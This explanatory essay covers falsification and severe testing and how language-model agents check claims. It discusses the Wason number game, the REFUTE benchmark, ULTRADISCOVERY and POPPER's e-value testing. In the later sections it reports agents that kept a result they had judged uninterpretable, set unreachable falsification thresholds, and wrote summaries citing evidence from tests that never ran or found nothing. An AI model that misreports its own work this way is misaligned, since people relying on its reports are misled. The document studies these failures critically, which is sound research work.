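Deborah Mayo, an American philosopher of science, argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. Popper also asked for severe tests, but Mayo, unlike him, treats passing one as positive evidence that the error it tests for is absent.

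A test can be severe for one claim and weak for another. If the fifty cities are large enough that chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 14%, the comparison is a severe test of the claim that cities that plant many trees have fewer heat deaths. But it is a weak test of the claim that the trees prevent those deaths, because differences in wealth could produce the same gap. Fa and Culjak's vitamin D agents ran even weaker tests, since each agent would probably have found what it was told to find whether or not it was true.

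The Bayesian account, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, puts a number on the claim itself. It starts from a prior, the probability that the claim is true before the test, and calculates a posterior, the probability after it. If the prior is p, a true claim passes with probability t and a false claim passes with probability f, then after a pass the posterior is

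pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If half of 1,000 claims are true, p is 0.5. A true claim passes the test with probability 0.95, so 475 of the 500 true claims pass. How strongly a pass supports a claim depends on how many of the 500 false claims also pass.

| Chance that a false claim passes | False claims that pass | Share of passing claims that are true | Share of failing claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
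| 95% | 475 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 400 | 54% | 20% |
| 5% | 25 | 95% | 5% |

A pass on the 80% test raises the probability only from 50% to 54%, but a failure lowers it from 50% to 20%. So a failure reported by a lenient checker can be useful evidence, even though a pass is hardly worth considering.

A pass is evidence for a claim only to the extent that true claims pass more often than false ones, so a strict checker can be useless too. If it rejects 95% of false claims but also 95% of true ones, a claim with a 50% probability of being true before the test still has a 50% probability after passing.

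The same arithmetic can deal with Duhem's problem if someone estimates how likely the auxiliary assumptions are to be true. Suppose the council gives the claim about trees a 50% chance of being true and the auxiliary assumptions a 90% chance of all being true, independently of the claim. Suppose also that the prediction can fail only if something in the group is false, and is equally likely to fail whichever part is false. After a failed prediction, the claim's probability falls to about 9%. If the auxiliary assumptions had only a 60% chance of all being true, it would fall to about 29%. This agrees with Duhem's remark that blaming one hypothesis means vouching for the others, and it gives the council a reason to check the trees and the death certificates before the results come in.

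Mayo and the Bayesians disagree about the role of prior probability. Suppose a model produces 1,000 speculative claims, of which only 10 are true, and each goes through the 5% test. About 10 true claims and 50 false ones pass, so a claim that has passed is still only about 16% likely to be true. A Bayesian concludes that nobody should believe it yet. Mayo objects that the number of true claims in the batch doesn't measure how well the test probed this one, and she doesn't think scientific hypotheses generally have probabilities of this kind. Einstein's theory of gravitation, for example, has no obvious batch to belong to.

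For claims from language models, the Bayesians have the stronger argument. A model produces claims in batches, so we can estimate a prior by counting how many of its earlier claims on similar questions turned out to be true. Without such a count, the prior may be little more than a guess, and the posterior will be no more reliable. Severity is then safer to report, because it doesn't require a prior. Neither account solves the problem of induction, since anyone who learned a test's error rates from past cases has to assume they will hold for the next one. Salmon would accept that assumption, but Popper would ask what justifies it.

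### "I tried to refute this and failed"

A model might say it has checked that a study it cites exists. If it only reread its answer, an invented study would probably have passed too. Opening the article at the cited page is a stronger test because an invented study would almost certainly fail it.

The report's value as evidence therefore depends mainly on how likely the test was to expose an error, as long as true claims usually pass. To judge that likelihood, a reader needs to know which error the model checked for and how. Opening the article is a severe test of whether the study exists, but it doesn't test whether the study ruled out wealth as the explanation.

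Developers can estimate the chance that the system will pass a false claim by giving it claims they know to be false and counting how many it passes. If it passes 80 out of 100, a report that it found nothing wrong is only weak evidence that a claim is true. A good score may still overstate how well the system catches errors, because the planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes itself.

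## Whether models look for evidence against their own claims

A model that checks its own claim usually chooses the test too, and it can easily choose one that the claim would pass even if it were false. People often do the same, as the psychologist Peter Wason showed in 1960 with a game about numbers. Researchers now use versions of it to test language models.

### Wason's number game

Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that they fitted a rule. To discover it, people proposed other sets of three numbers, wrote down their reasons, and heard each time whether the set fitted. They could guess the rule at any time, and after a wrong guess they could continue until they gave up or 45 minutes had passed.

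Suppose a player guesses that the numbers have to go up by two. She tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and hears "yes" each time. By now she is fairly sure, but the rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so she will never hear "no" if she only tries sets like these. If she tried 1, 2, 3, she would expect "no", hear "yes", and know that her guess was wrong.

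A test is compatible if the numbers fit the player's current guess and incompatible if they don't. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of Wason's 29 players got the rule right with their first announcement and 21 got it eventually. The six averaged 1.79 incompatible tests for every compatible one, while the others averaged 0.24.

Psychologists came to call the preference for compatible tests "confirmation bias". Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what goes by that name is better understood as a "positive test strategy", a habit of testing cases one expects to fit. Testing such cases can still refute a guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", the player would have heard "no" as soon as she tried 1,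 3, 5.

The table shows which tests could refute the guess "goes up by two" under three rules. The starting numbers 2, 4, 6 fit all three rules.

| True rule | How the guess compares with it | Tests that could refute the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | The guess is narrower | Only incompatible ones, such as 1, 2, 3 |
| Even numbers that go up by two | The guess is broader | Only compatible ones, such as 1, 3, 5 |
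| Any even numbers | Each allows sets that the other rules out | Both kinds, such as 1, 3, 5 or 8, 2, 4 |

Wason's rule was so broad that nearly any guess suggested by 2, 4, 6 would be narrower, which made compatible tests look worse than they are. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a later study of human players, argues that people can solve the task without trying to disconfirm anything. But a player doesn't know which row of the table she is in, so it makes sense to try both kinds of test.

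### The same game with language models

Jhaveri and colleagues built their version from sets of three whole numbers that fit four rules at once. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, mix positive with negative, and include a multiple of 3. One of the four is the hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, the model states a guess, proposes three numbers, and is told whether they fit the hidden rule. It is never told whether a guess is right. A second language model marks the guesses, and the game counts as solved if any of them was correct, so a model can succeed without settling on the rule. Each model played 80 games.

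To calculate the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, the researchers had another model translate each guess into a few lines of Python, then ran that code on the numbers proposed next. A ratio of 0.5 means one incompatible test for every two compatible ones.

The paper's count of eleven models includes three models twice, once with a long chain of thought ("thinking on") and once without, so there are eight different models. The strongest was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and none is a 2026 frontier model.

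Each model played under three sets of instructions. The plain version closely followed Wason's. In the "opposites" version, the model had to pick a feature of the previous example, choose three numbers with the opposite feature, and see whether they still fitted. In the "two rules" version, it had to find one rule for the sets that fit, called DAX, and another for those that don't, called MED. Psychologists had already tried both ideas on people. The table gives the share of games solved, with the ratio in brackets.

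| Model | Plain | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking on** | | | |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3 14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3 32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ 32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
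| **Thinking off** | | | |
| Qwen3 8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
| Qwen3 14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |

Under plain instructions every model favoured compatible tests. Qwen3 32B with thinking on made about seven of them for each incompatible one.

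Across the six rows with thinking on, the two special instructions raised discovery from an average of 42% to 56%, which is the paper's headline result. Both instructions helped every model in these rows. With thinking off, the average rose from 19% to 25% under the opposites instruction but fell to 13% under the two-rules instruction. Among the thinking models, Qwen3 14B gained most, improving by 24 percentage points with the two-rules instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained least, solving four more games out of 80 with either instruction. It started from a much higher score, so its small gain doesn't show how much a stronger model would gain on a harder task.

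Models that made more incompatible tests also tended to solve more games, but some results in the table don't fit the explanation that the tests made the difference. Turning thinking on raised success for all three Qwen models while lowering the ratio, in the 14B model from 0.72 to 0.19. QwQ gained nine points from the opposites instruction with almost no change in its ratio. Some of the incompatible tests made with thinking off may be mistakes, since those models wrote only about 7 to 14 tokens per turn and could easily propose numbers that didn't fit their own guess.

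Besides encouraging doubt, the opposites instruction directs the model to work on one feature at a time and to treat that feature as probably irrelevant if the new numbers still fit. This is a good way to isolate a rule even when a player is sure of her guess. Longer reasoning may also have contributed. Qwen3 8B went from about 1,090 tokens per turn to about 1,720 with opposites and about 2,140 with two rules, although QwQ wrote less with opposites and still improved.

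Which instruction works best depends on the rule. For rules about sign, such as "all negative", the thinking models solved 14% of games under plain instructions, 26% with the opposites instruction and 72% with the two-rules instruction. For rules about number properties, such as "all prime", the two-rules instruction lowered success from 65% to 57%. With only 15 games about sign per model, the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a jump that large. Developers therefore probably can't rely on a single instruction to "look for counterexamples" in every case.

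### Training the habit

Jhaveri and colleagues also recorded 1,600 games in which a model followed the opposites instruction, then trained a model to propose the same tests when given only the plain instructions. An 8B model trained on the 32B model's games almost tripled its success on rules that had not appeared in training.

The trained models then took a test adapted from research on how children learn about causes. Some objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. The model has to work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs any one of them, all of them or exactly one. Models trained on the number game did better than untrained ones, so they had learned something more general than how to choose numbers. They did worse than untrained models given an opposites instruction written for the blicket task. That instruction raised Qwen3 32B from 57% to 86% with thinking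 on.

In a third experiment, the models tried difficult math competition problems. After each wrong answer, the researchers told the model it was wrong and asked it to review its reasoning, up to five times. On AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American math competition, the trained 8B model eventually solved 60% and the untrained one 33%. On a harder set called BeyondAIME, they solved 40% and 30%. The 32B model gained seven points on one set and two on the other, which chance could easily explain.

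The message "your answer is wrong" is a very good external check. A model told this doesn't need to doubt its own answer, only to avoid repeating it. The experiment is therefore evidence that training in one kind of exploration helps with another, but it isn't evidence about whether models can correct themselves without feedback.

### Finding the input that breaks a program

Counterexamples are harder to find in faulty software. For example, a program meant to return the largest number in a list might start with 0 as its answer and replace it whenever it finds a larger number. It works for 3, 8, 5 and for most lists a hurried tester would type in, but for −3, −8 it returns 0 instead of −3. Telling the tester to think of counterexamples may help a little, but to find this one she has to notice that the code assumes at least one number is zero or greater.

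*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark that tests whether models can find inputs that break wrong programs. It contains 324 such programs from the programming contest site Codeforces. The model receives the problem and the wrong program, and has to write code that generates an input on which the program fails. A checker confirms that the input obeys the problem's rules, then compares the program's output with that of a correct solution. The researchers gave priority to programs that had passed every original test before another contestant broke them, and removed programs that random inputs could break.

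The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, refuted about 9% of the programs. Sinha and colleagues estimate from its contest rating that it could have solved about 48% of the problems from scratch, and they conclude that refuting a solution can be harder than producing one. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because they picked the programs partly for having errors that were hard to find, and the 48% is only an estimate. Still, 9% is a poor result for a model that is otherwise good at these problems.

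More information helped only a little. Showing o3-mini the correct program as well as the faulty one raised its score only from 8.6% to 9.3%. When the models could run code up to ten times before answering, only DeepSeek-R1 improved noticeably, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Sinha and colleagues then asked the models to search for counterexamples. A model had to write a generator of random inputs and a slow but simple solution to the same problem, then run both until the simple solution and the suspect program disagreed. About 35% of attempts ended with a false counterexample, usually because the simple solution was wrong. In the next experiment, the search compared the suspect program with a correct one. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 4.0% to 15.1%, the best result in the study. The same model had scored only 3.7% when it could read the correct program but had no search to run against it.

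These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform. Newer work often includes a reliable way to check results from the start. The agent in *CodeHacker* (2026) looks for valid inputs that make a particular contest entry fail, and the contest's judging program checks whether it has succeeded. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) gives the model a trusted reference program and asks for a varied set of inputs, including the smallest, the largest and those likely to cause numbers to overflow. An input counts against a program if the reference handles it and the program crashes, runs out of time or gives a different output.

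Training can also use a judge. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), the second stage rewards a model only for a test that a correct program passes and a given faulty program fails. In one example from the paper, a model wrote 32 programs for a difficult contest problem. Three passed all the public tests, and one new test then showed that two of those three were wrong. This example is a good illustration of what such a test is for, but it doesn't establish how often the method succeeds.

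Someone who asks a model for new software usually has no correct program to compare it with. Training a model against known solutions could still teach it what to look for when no solution is available.

### Giving up a theory without replacing it

In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an imaginary world to find out what agents do when their theory fails and they have nothing to replace it with. Scientists can face this problem, but programmers who find a failing input usually have a good idea of what to fix.

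The world has five areas, including a fen where machines draw on a shared resource, a floor where shipments wait, and a registry. Time passes in ticks, and the world resets after every 24, leaving the agent with only its notes. The agent can take 200 actions, such as moving, reading an instrument, waiting, or altering an object. It gets no score or hints from the world.

The agent begins with a theory that each visible object is a separate individual working at its own rate. The theory is exactly right in the opening examples, but later readings depart from it in all five areas, and every 24-tick cycle ends in a stall across the whole world. The agent has to explain the stall and predict three instrument readings that will follow an intervention it has never observed.

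Several objects can belong to one hidden individual, which acts once per tick and takes turns among its objects. If three objects share an individual, each is active only every third tick. The stall occurs when maintenance merges 36 objects into nine individuals at the end of each cycle, so that only nine objects can be active on any tick.

Li and colleagues list eighteen findings that an agent could make on the way to this explanation, three in each area and three that connect the areas. A finding counts only if the agent has produced the evidence and written the conclusion in its notes. The task is hard because each area also offers an excuse for keeping the old theory. The readings in one area could be due to a limit on capacity, in another to a shared power supply, and in a third to signals colliding. An agent can keep adding such excuses, which Lakatos would call degenerating repairs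 unless they correctly predicted something new.

Eleven models from 2026 played, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In an average of 46.1% of games where they had to find the explanation themselves, the models retracted the claim that every object is a separate individual. No agent in those games proposed that objects share a hidden label or rewrote the theory in new variables.

Very few agents collected all the evidence that Li and colleagues had linked to any of these steps. Agents with all the evidence against the old claim always retracted it, but agents with all the evidence for a step towards the new theory never took that step. Moving to the new theory is harder because someone has to think of the idea that objects with the same hidden label are one individual, which doesn't follow from the readings. Given a few assumptions about the instruments, the readings do imply that the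 objects are not all separate individuals.

On five of the models, Li and colleagues compared three scaffolds with a minimal loop that left every decision to the agent.

| Scaffold | What it does | Extra findings, out of 18 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | Periodically rewrites a summary of the best account, the open puzzles and the contradicted beliefs | 0.23 | −0.08 to 0.55 |
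| Falsification | Keeps rival accounts with their predictions, and screens each test by which of them it could refute | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.56 |
| Evolution | Varies a set of candidate mechanisms and keeps those that best fit past events | 0.18 | −0.10 to 0.50 |

The falsification scaffold, which borrows from a system called POPPER, made agents more likely to intervene. They made no intervention in 18 of 39 games under the minimal loop, compared with 5 of 39 under this scaffold. But they gained only about a quarter of a finding. The interval includes zero, so there may have been no gain, and a gain of a whole finding looks unlikely. Falsification also used about twenty times as many additional model calls as self-critique, for much the same result.

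Li and colleagues tested whether the agents lacked only the right idea by giving them a document that described the hidden law in general terms, without the details needed to apply it. Where the agents still had to gather readings from each area themselves, interventions rose from 5.0 to 14.8 per game. Overall, the document added about one finding. Even with this help, no agent predicted all three readings exactly within 200 actions. An agent can therefore be given the replacement theory and still fail to connect it with the evidence.

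Li and colleagues also ran two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, inside their developers' coding tools. Claude Fable 5.1 made 7.6 findings per game and GPT-6 Astra made 7.1, compared with an average of 3.5 for the eleven models on the same versions of the world. Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote the variables in five of the eight games in which it had no description of the law. Neither system proposed the hidden label in any game without that description. With 600 actions and every available aid, Claude Fable 5.1 once predicted all three readings. Because the model and the surrounding software changed together, nobody can tell which caused the improvement.

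All of this comes from one invented world. Human volunteers haven't played it yet, and people might also find it very hard.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that comparing existing theories more carefully wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to three explanations of the city council's figures. The first gives the observed figures a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the others give them 1 in 10,000 each. If the model assumes that one of the three is right, Bayes's formula gives the first explanation a probability of 83%. But the figures are very unlikely even under that explanation, and the real cause may not be on the list. The paper recommends checking separately how well each explanation predicts the data, and keeping a record of anomalies.

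### Objections that don't change the conclusion

An agent can also find a fatal objection to its own result, write it down and publish the result anyway. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trying to forecast the load on heating and cooling systems. It reported that a simple, interpretable model did 22.4% better than a neural network.

The neural network had barely learned anything. Its R² was 0.076, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The agent had noted that values above 0.6 were typical. In a review of its own report, it wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable". It could easily have retrained the network or added a comparison with a very simple forecast, but it did neither and left the 22.4% at the start of the abstract.

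Fei and colleagues examined 800 runs, in which eight combinations of model and software each attempted 100 research tasks. They report that in 82.5% of runs the agent identified a serious flaw during its review but did not change its conclusion. In 60.8% it failed to address evidence against its claim. In 44.6% it named a result that would disprove its hypothesis but set a threshold that could not be reached, which formally met Popper's demand for a potential falsifier without testing the claim.

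An AI judge produced these percentages. It agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs, but the researchers consider the category containing the 82.5% figure less certain than the rest. They attribute the failures to the models rather than the software around them because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations. That doesn't follow, because no model ran in more than one software environment, and six of the eight combinations used Claude Code.

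The software may be easier to change. Fei and colleagues suggest that if an agent describes a result as uninterpretable in its review, the system could block the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. They didn't test this, and it wouldn't help with objections the agent never thought of.

Other experiments have also found that agents' conclusions often don't follow from their evidence. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed agents' reasoning in eight scientific domains. The agents collected some evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the records, and they revised a belief because something had refuted it in only 26%. The choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success that the statistical model explained. But the experiments covered just two scaffolds, both general ways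 of letting a model reason and use tools. Neither required the agent to seek refutation, so the 1.5% isn't evidence that such a requirement would fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also labelled the reasoning records.

Requiring agents to update their beliefs seems to have some effect. In experiments in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that only planned their work went from hypothesis to test to evidence, then to another hypothesis or test, without stating how the evidence had affected their beliefs. A protocol that tied each change of belief to a particular piece of evidence led to explicit revisions, some from doubt to belief and some from belief to doubt. The agents assigned the probabilities themselves, so a revision may still be in the wrong direction.

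Prior knowledge is one reason models ignore evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) found that agents often kept their original answers when researchers changed the evidence in biological data tasks. Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy by the usual measure but 41% by one that took account of whether they had used the evidence. Agents responded more to reversed evidence when the gene names were hidden, which suggests that they could analyse the data but had recognised the genes and answered from memory. A model that has read many articles in favour of street trees could likewise answer from memory instead of using the council's death records.

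### When it helps to look for a refutation

In the number game, choosing what to test is almost the only hard part. The model learns at once whether a set of numbers fits the hidden rule, and the answer is always correct. Most hidden rules are broad, so an unusual set of numbers has a good chance of exposing a narrow guess. The model is then prompted to guess again, and it can state most of the rules in a few ordinary words. Telling the model to try opposites improves its choice of test, which is often enough for it to find the rule.

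The same instruction can't be expected to help as much with a faulty program, because choosing a good test there requires understanding the code. In the world of ULTRADISCOVERY, the agents had trouble forming the new theory and connecting evidence from different areas, and extra tests didn't solve either problem. The agent with the broken neural network had already found the objection, but it needed something to make it change the abstract.

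No experiment has varied all these conditions with the same models, so this explanation could be wrong. A developer could test it by adding a falsification scaffold to two versions of a task that differ only in whether the system requires the agent to revise any claim its own tests contradict. If the requirement made no difference, that would cast serious doubt on the explanation.

A model that refutes the street-tree claim may not have a better explanation to replace it. If the pattern disappears among cities of similar wealth, wealth is the obvious alternative, but the pattern could also disappear for a reason nobody has thought of.

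## Running tests and adding up the evidence

One test rarely settles a claim, so a system that checks claims has to combine several results, but each added test is another chance for error. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of appearing to support a false claim. A system that runs up to five independent tests and accepts a claim at the first positive result will accept about 41% of false claims. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) introduced POPPER to avoid this problem. Language models design and run its tests, and a statistical rule determines when the evidence is strong enough. The falsification scaffold in the ULTRADISCOVERY experiments was partly based on POPPER.

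### From a hypothesis to a p-value

POPPER starts with a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". Interleukin-2, or IL-2, is a protein that immune cells use to signal to one another. The system then tries to reject the null hypothesis that the relation is absent, which in this case means that ZAP70 does not regulate IL-2.

A language model acting as the design agent proposes a test for something that should be absent if the null hypothesis is true, such as a correlation between the activity of the two genes across body tissues. The model can see the column names and an example row from each available data table, along with the results of earlier tests, but not the rest of the data. Before submitting its proposal, it checks whether the test repeats an earlier one, whether the test can be run on the available data, and whether the test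 should find nothing if the null hypothesis is true.

Another model call, the relevance checker, then scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1. In Huang and colleagues' published runs, a proposal scoring 0.8 goes ahead and one scoring 0.6 goes back to the design agent.

An execution agent writes Python code for the test, runs it on the data, fixes any errors and returns a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In a run on a gene called GRAP2, the agent measured the correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2 activity across tissues, then shuffled the IL-2 figures 999 times. Thirty shuffles gave a correlation at least as strong as the real one. Counting the real arrangement too, that is 31 out of 1,000, so p = 0.031. A correlation at least this strong would therefore turn up about 3% of the time if the two genes' figures were unrelated,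 which is not the same as a 3.1% chance that the null hypothesis is true.

### Adding up the results

POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, using the formula

e = κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 divided by the square root of p. The system multiplies the e-values together and rejects the null hypothesis if the total reaches 1/α. Here α is the highest acceptable rate of Type I errors, which are announcements of findings that aren't there. Huang and colleagues used α = 0.1, so the total had to reach 10. Until it does, the design agent proposes another test, up to a limit of three or five depending on the task.

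A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, which leaves the total unchanged. Smaller p-values raise the total, and larger ones lower it by at most half. A single p-value of 0.0025 is enough to reach 10.

The run on ZAP70 took four tests.

| What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact between ZAP70's protein and proteins in the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
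| Correlation between ZAP70 and IL-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| A link between genetic variants that affect ZAP70 and IL-2 pathway activity | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| A link between rare variants in ZAP70 and immune traits related to IL-2 | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

Huang and colleagues report the p-values and the totals 0.5, 2.67 and 30.78. The other figures follow if κ is 0.5 and the test that returned no p-value counts as p = 1. Without that test, the total would be about 61. Their record of a run on another gene, LCP2, supports both assumptions. When the execution agent couldn't carry out a test in that run, it returned p = 1 and the total became 0.5. A second p-value of 1 reduced the total to 0.25.

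A failed test therefore counts slightly against the hypothesis. This is sensible, because a system that ignored failed tests could improve its totals by failing whenever the data looked unpromising.

### Why false alarms are limited

An e-value can't be negative, and its average must be at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The formula meets both conditions whenever the p-value is valid. If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is either equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 or tends to be larger than a p-value spread evenly over that range. In the first case, the average e-value is the integral of κp^(κ−1) from 0 to 1, which is 1.

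The product of e-values behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything he has on one fair bet after another. Whatever rule he uses to decide when to stop, he will leave with no more than £1 on average. His chance of leaving with £10 or more is at most 1 in 10, because otherwise his average would be more than £1. In the same way, if the null hypothesis is true, the product of POPPER's e-values has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10.

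This argument needs three assumptions:

- **Implication.** If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test is true as well.
- **Fairness at each step.** If a test's null hypothesis is true, its e-value averages at most 1, even given all the data that earlier tests used. The data also can't have influenced the models' training.
- **No looking ahead.** The decision to stop depends only on the data used so far.

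Suppose the null hypothesis is true. By the implication assumption, every test's null hypothesis is then true as well, so by fairness no test raises the total on average, whatever the earlier results. In symbols, if Eᵢ is the total after test i, the average of Eᵢ given the past is Eᵢ₋₁ times the average of eᵢ given the past, which is at most Eᵢ₋₁. The system can't look ahead, so it can't raise the average total by choosing when to stop. The final total is therefore at most 1 on average, and the chance that the final total reaches 1/α is at most α.

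Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, requires the tests to be independent and their number to be fixed in advance. With e-values, the system can look at the total after each test and decide whether to continue.

### How well it worked

Huang and colleagues used two collections of hypotheses. One, DiscoveryBench, has 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and biology. The other is about genes that regulate one of two immune proteins, IL-2 or interferon-gamma. It draws on 22 tables with about 85 million records, and they used laboratory experiments that altered genes to decide which hypotheses to treat as true. To create false hypotheses, they randomly shuffled columns of the data, which breaks any real relation.

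The table gives the Type I error rate, followed by the power, meaning the share of true hypotheses that the system validated.

| Method | DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
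| ReAct, a general agent that reasons and runs code | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

POPPER's error rates were all close to or below the 10% target. Removing the relevance checker raised them to 30% or more on the gene tasks, even though the formula and threshold stayed the same. ReAct rarely raised false alarms on those tasks, but it also rarely detected real effects.

These results come from models released in 2024, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they varied widely by model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 78% of the false IL-2 hypotheses. With OpenAI's o1, it validated 3%, but its power on the same task was only 34%. The guarantee holds only if the model designs suitable tests and calculates valid p-values, which Haiku evidently often failed to do.

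The shuffling can also make the error rates look better than they would be in practice. False hypotheses in real research often come with a real correlation that has some other cause, and shuffling removes that correlation. If somebody shuffled the street-tree figures among the fifty cities, the figures would no longer be related to heat deaths or to wealth. A system that always mistook the effect of wealth for the effect of trees could therefore pass this check perfectly.

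Huang and colleagues also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians on 18 of the IL-2 hypotheses, half of them false. POPPER was 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests, with no statistically significant difference in error rate or power. But nine false hypotheses are too few to compare error rates, because someone who wrongly validated 20% of false hypotheses would still have a 13% chance of making no mistakes on nine of them.

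POPPER's developers used o1 to sort the records of 128 cases where POPPER reached the wrong conclusion by what went wrong, and checked 30 of its labels by hand. The most common problem, in 35.9% of failures, was that an agent misread a p-value or ignored something that made it invalid. In 28.1%, the tests were too weak to settle the question, and in 17.2%, a test could succeed even if the hypothesis was false. Only one failure involved invented data or results.

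### Can agents calculate a valid p-value?

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models. Its 425 tasks came from economics papers, biology papers and statistics teaching materials. Each agent received a question and a dataset, chose a statistical method, and reported a p-value and a conclusion. The paper compared these with the results of an expert analysis.

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached the right conclusion in 92.9% of runs on the easier tasks but only 58.3% on the harder ones, where random guessing would score 50%. On the harder tasks, it reached the right conclusion with a p-value close to the expert one in 30.5% of runs. In one example about cancer genetics, it identified a few extreme values that were distorting the data, but still used a method sensitive to them and reported a relation that wasn't there. This is similar to the case of the agent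 that called its own comparison uninterpretable but kept it in the abstract.

The 30.5% may be slightly harsh, because Miao and colleagues acknowledge that more than one method can be defensible for a task. The harder tasks also include data they deliberately corrupted. Still, one mistake of this kind can break POPPER's guarantee. If the correct p-value is 0.3 and the agent reports 0.001, the e-value goes from 0.9 to almost 16, which alone takes a total of 1 past the threshold.

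Training can help models draw correct conclusions. Miao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on artificial datasets with known answers, and its score for correct conclusions on the harder tasks rose from 51.5% to 65.8%. They haven't tested it inside a system like POPPER. Since POPPER, *E-valuator* (2025) has applied sequential testing to verifiers, which are programs that judge an agent's work.

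### Right answers from the wrong tests

Huang and colleagues present the LCP2 run as a success because POPPER validated a hypothesis they count as true, but the details of the run are less reassuring.

The execution agent was supposed to test whether LCP2 and IL-2 activity are correlated. It printed a shortened list of the genes in the table and, because neither gene was on it, concluded that both were missing from the table. Three tests later, another search of the same table found 54 entries for LCP2. A test for physical contact between LCP2's protein and proteins in the IL-2 pathway found none. After a test of genetic variants gave p = 0.094, the evidence total was about 0.4.

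The last test checked whether LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere. It is (p = 0.00008), and this result raised the total to 22.7. But many genes unrelated to IL-2 are also more active in immune tissues, so this test can easily succeed when the main null hypothesis is true. The test therefore violates the implication assumption, and POPPER would not have validated the hypothesis without it. In a run on another gene, RAB39A, the design agent proposed the same kind of test and rejected it for this reason.

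The relevance checker gave the immune-tissue test a score of 0.8. Its instructions may be partly responsible, because they tell it to consider the strength of the evidence, the biological mechanism and how much the result would predict, but not directly whether the test should find nothing if the main hypothesis is false. Three of the researchers scored 90 proposals themselves and considered 77% strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the checker.

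POPPER's final summary of the LCP2 run also contains false statements. It lists a strong correlation between LCP2 and IL-2, though the test for that never ran. It also lists significant physical contact, which the relevant test did not find. The total of 22.7 is calculated correctly, but someone who read only the summary would think three separate lines of evidence supported the hypothesis.

A different problem with the GRAP2 run is that all four tests used the same table of gene activity. The first test measured the correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2, and the last compared that correlation with those of randomly chosen genes. Each result raised the total, which reached 20.9 even though the strongest single test had an e-value of only about 3. Once a test has used the table, the correlation is already fixed, so testing it again isn't a new fair bet and the fairness assumption fails. The error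 rates on shuffled data stayed near 10%, so this reuse may do little harm on average, but the mathematical proof no longer explains why. A stricter version of POPPER would use separate data for each test.

### The null hypothesis takes the risk

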